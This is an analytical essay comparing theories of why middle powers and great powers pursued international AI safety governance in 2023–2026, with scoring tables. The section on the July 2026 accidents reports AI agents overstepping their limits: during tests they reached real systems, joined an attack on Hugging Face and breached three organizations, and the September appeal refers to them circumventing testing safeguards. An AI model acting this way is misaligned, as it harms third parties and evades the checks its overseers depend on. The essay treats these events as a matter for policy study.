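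The two powers also compete for smaller countries' support, which they would not do if those countries were irrelevant. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at its Shanghai conference in July. Chinese commentators thought this had made Washington more eager to talk.

### Access, investment and bargaining strength

On the interest account, middle powers use the language of safety to get things they want more, such as investment and access to models. At the 2025 Paris summit, for example, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, while participants presented work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels away from the venue. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussion of risk as "excised" rather than just given a lower priority.

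Access became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Chatham House reported in June that 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, received the model, along with more than 40 other organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and the European Union was offered access after talks. Most other governments could not use the model to look for weaknesses in their hospitals and banks.

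Advice to middle powers often treats access to AI as something to bargain for. One strategy in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is to commit to a single superpower in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Brookings recommends using public procurement to build up domestic suppliers. Forethought, a research group, wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies.

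Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a more general theory about "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technology to matter to both the United States and China and enough freedom to avoid siding completely with either. The two powers cannot fully verify each other's AI systems, partly because even developers do not fully understand how their models work. Tran argues that both powers therefore need audits and certificates from countries they trust, which gives those countries influence.

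Tran describes a different strategy for each of three states:

- **South Korea delays.** More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it is an American ally. It obtained temporary American permission to keep supplying equipment to Korean factories in China, which gave the companies time to adjust.
- **Singapore chooses partners by task.** It works with the United States, China and the European Union on different subjects, and designs audits and standards that fit several countries' rules.
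- **India changes the subject.** As host of the G20 in 2023, it shifted discussion of AI from precaution towards development and inclusion.

The theory explains well why India put affordable access ahead of frontier safety in New Delhi. It is less useful for predicting who signs what. South Korea and India did not sign the September appeal, which looks like hedging, but signing it alongside 20 other governments could also have been hedging. Tran does not assume that governments choose these strategies deliberately, so their stated intentions cannot show whether they were hedging. None of the three cases shows the United States or China relying on a swing state's certificate for a frontier model.

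The September appeal is a broader problem for the interest account. Governments that mainly wanted American models had little to gain from supporting an international institution that the Trump administration was likely to oppose. They may have thought that signing would do them no harm and that a coalition would later bargain better than each country alone. But if a signature counts as self-interested whether it pleases or annoys Washington, no signature could be evidence against the interest account.

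### Leicht's case against constraining developers from abroad

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks middle powers waste their influence when they try to constrain frontier developers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he argues that the efforts of AI safety advocates who work with these governments fail and do harm.

Leicht's main example of failure is the EU's AI Act, which uses access to the European market to influence how foreign companies develop models. He notes that the EU has delayed enforcement several times, and he expects that a developer facing a burdensome rule would ask the American government for help. He argues that such laws work best when technical officials negotiate them before politicians pay attention, and that AI is now too prominent for that. He has even less hope for the UN, and suspects that most of the powerful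 people who make decisions about AI have never heard of the red lines appeal.

He thinks these efforts do harm because of how they look to others. American opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European ideas, which weakens safety advocates in the country where most developers are based. Politicians in middle powers may also distrust advocates who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause rather than on their own country's needs.

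Leicht would rather have these governments prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism and for losing income to American AI companies. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. He concedes only that middle powers might influence development if they became strong enough to be a third centre of AI. In an interview with Tom Reed, he estimated that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, more than 1,500 times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps explain why governments prefer to promote norms.

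Later events support much of Leicht's claim that outside pressure fails. Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN, and Britain lost early access to new models at Washington's request. Britain regained that access by lobbying for it rather than by trying to restrict American companies. Access of this kind is a national interest that Leicht wants governments to pursue.

His claim about harm is weaker. He gives no measure of the damage, and American policy moved towards testing while middle powers were becoming more vocal. In early June, Trump signed an order asking developers to let government agencies test models for 30 days before release, though developers could refuse. In September, six companies accepted outside audits under the White House Accord. These changes do not prove that foreign pressure helped, but they are hard to reconcile with a serious backlash against safety.

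Protecting a country and constraining developers can also require the same measures, such as sharing reports of serious AI incidents.

Leicht's argument is a problem for the interest account, though both emphasize national advantage. If campaigning for frontier controls harms a middle power's interests, those interests do not explain why its leaders do it. The leaders may misjudge the country's interests, want easy publicity or believe in the cause.

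### Did the accidents of July 2026 move governments?

The accident explanation holds that governments act when something goes wrong. Chatham House argues that a crisis forces officials to decide quickly and makes it harder for governments to block a proposal. Its examples include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international norms on nuclear safety and openness, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger capital requirements for banks. In both cases, experts had long understood the risks.

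Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* describes a similar delay after the First World War. There were good arguments for ending the naval arms race, but it continued until 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The race ended because the great powers' incentives changed, not because of an accident, so this case supports the great-power account at least as well.

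In July 2026 two developers found that their AI agents had reached real systems during tests. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that attackers had broken into its systems. According to its August technical report, OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

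| Date in 2026 | Official text or agreement | Days after 16 July | Feature that fits the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | US–China agreement to hold an AI dialogue | Before | None |
| Early June | US order on voluntary testing | Before | None |
| 21 September | Call for Control | 67 | Refers to AI systems evading test safeguards |
| 25 September | US–China incident channel | 71 | Lets the two governments communicate about incidents |
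| 29 September | White House Accord | 75 | Companies monitor models during training as well as use |
| 9 November | Paris Call | 116 | Developers can stop models in training and internal use |

The link is clearest for the September appeal. The text published by the President of Finland refers near the beginning to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards", and Hindustan Times notes that the appeal also mentions unauthorized access to real-world systems. According to DCNews, the sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face to show that the matter was urgent.

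The dates alone are weaker evidence, because national leaders gather at the UN every September anyway. The previous year is a useful comparison. In September 2025, campaigners published the red lines appeal around the same meeting, but no similar group of leaders produced its own text. One did in 2026, after the accidents, but by then Anthropic had also released Mythos and company heads were calling for a slower pace.

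Accidents cannot explain why the United States and China began talking, because they had agreed to do so two months earlier. Accidents could better explain the incident channel, which was announced only in September. Bessent also said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak. Mythos was a product launch, so it is weak evidence for the accident account, even though it came before both the May agreement and the June order. If every alarming launch counted as an accident, almost any government decision would come shortly after one.

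A shock can also fail to produce agreement. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted hospitals across England and more than 200,000 computers worldwide, but the UN expert group on cyber norms ended its talks that June without consensus.

Another reply is that a shock is not enough without ready-made proposals. After studying WannaCry, the financial crisis and COVID-19, Chatham House itself concluded that attempts to build institutions and monitoring from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail. After the financial crisis, for example, governments built the Financial Stability Board from a forum that had existed for ten years. When accidents gave Finland and Norway an occasion to act, they likewise drew mostly on earlier campaigns' proposals for independent testing and an international agency.

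### Comparing the predictions

The two norm theories and their three rivals make different predictions about the same five observations. Some of the predictions below are inferences, because neither the theorists nor their critics were writing about all five observations.

| Account | Who attends? | Who signs? | How precise is the text? | Do institutes survive a change of government? | What happens after an accident? |
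|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power | Both powers, while the forum is useful | Allies follow Washington | Vague if both powers sign | Yes, if they serve national security | The two powers deal with each other |
| Interest | States seeking investment or access | States that gain something or pay nothing | Precise on benefits, vague on controls | Yes, if they bring access | Each state seeks protection for itself |
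| Accident | More states after a shock | More states after a shock | Stricter on whatever failed | Only while the danger feels recent | Binding rules follow quickly |
| Norm life cycle | More states as the norm gains standing | More states adopt the same standard | Clearer as governments write it down | Yes, as testing becomes routine | Campaigners' proposals win new supporters |
| Niche diplomacy | States that trust the host | A coalition around a credible sponsor, even without the great powers | Precise where the sponsor has expertise | Yes, if they give the state influence | A middle power takes the initiative |

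In the next table, 2 means that the prediction fits the record well, 1 that it fits partly and 0 that it fits badly.

| Observation | Great-power | Interest | Accident | Norm life cycle | Niche diplomacy | Separates the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **Hardly** |
| Signatures | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Precision | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Survival of institutes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **Hardly** |
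| After an accident | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Partly |
| Total without the two marked "Hardly" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | |

Summit attendance is poor evidence because four of the five accounts predict that many states will attend. The summits grew between 2023 and early 2026 without a major accident, which counts slightly against the accident account. The survival of the institutes is also poor evidence because several accounts could explain it. The British and American bodies both outlasted changes of government, but they may have survived because they served national security, brought access, gave Britain influence or had become routine.

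Signatures are more informative. Most of the American allies that had backed outside testing at Bletchley signed in Paris even though the United States refused, and 20 countries joined the Nordic appeal without either great power. The great-power account therefore loses a point, and niche diplomacy gains support. The New Delhi text drew the broadest support and required little of its signatories, as the interest account predicts. The norm life cycle scores 0 because the number of signatories grew while the commitment to testing disappeared.

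The great-power account best explains how precise the declarations were. Every summit declaration on civilian AI that both the United States and China signed was general, and the 2023 statement on outside testing came from a group without China. The commercial-interest account explains precision only partly, because the New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary arrangements even for access.

After the July accidents, the United States and China set up a private channel, while Norway and Finland wrote a public appeal. The accident account correctly predicted renewed attention, but it also predicted binding rules, and none of the texts in the chronology since July is binding. The account would score higher if timing were counted as a separate observation.

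The life-cycle theory's low score depends on the assumption that the testing norm should already be spreading. If the norm is still emerging, the score is unfair, but the theory then predicts little about the past three years. One-point differences elsewhere in the table mean little, since another reader could reasonably change several scores.

The US–China trade truce could be a better test of the great-power account. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the truce expires in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If the truce collapses and the AI incident channel closes with it, the channel probably depended on the wider US–China bargain. If officials keep using the channel during a trade dispute, a better explanation would be fear of another accident or a shared belief that governments should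 warn each other.
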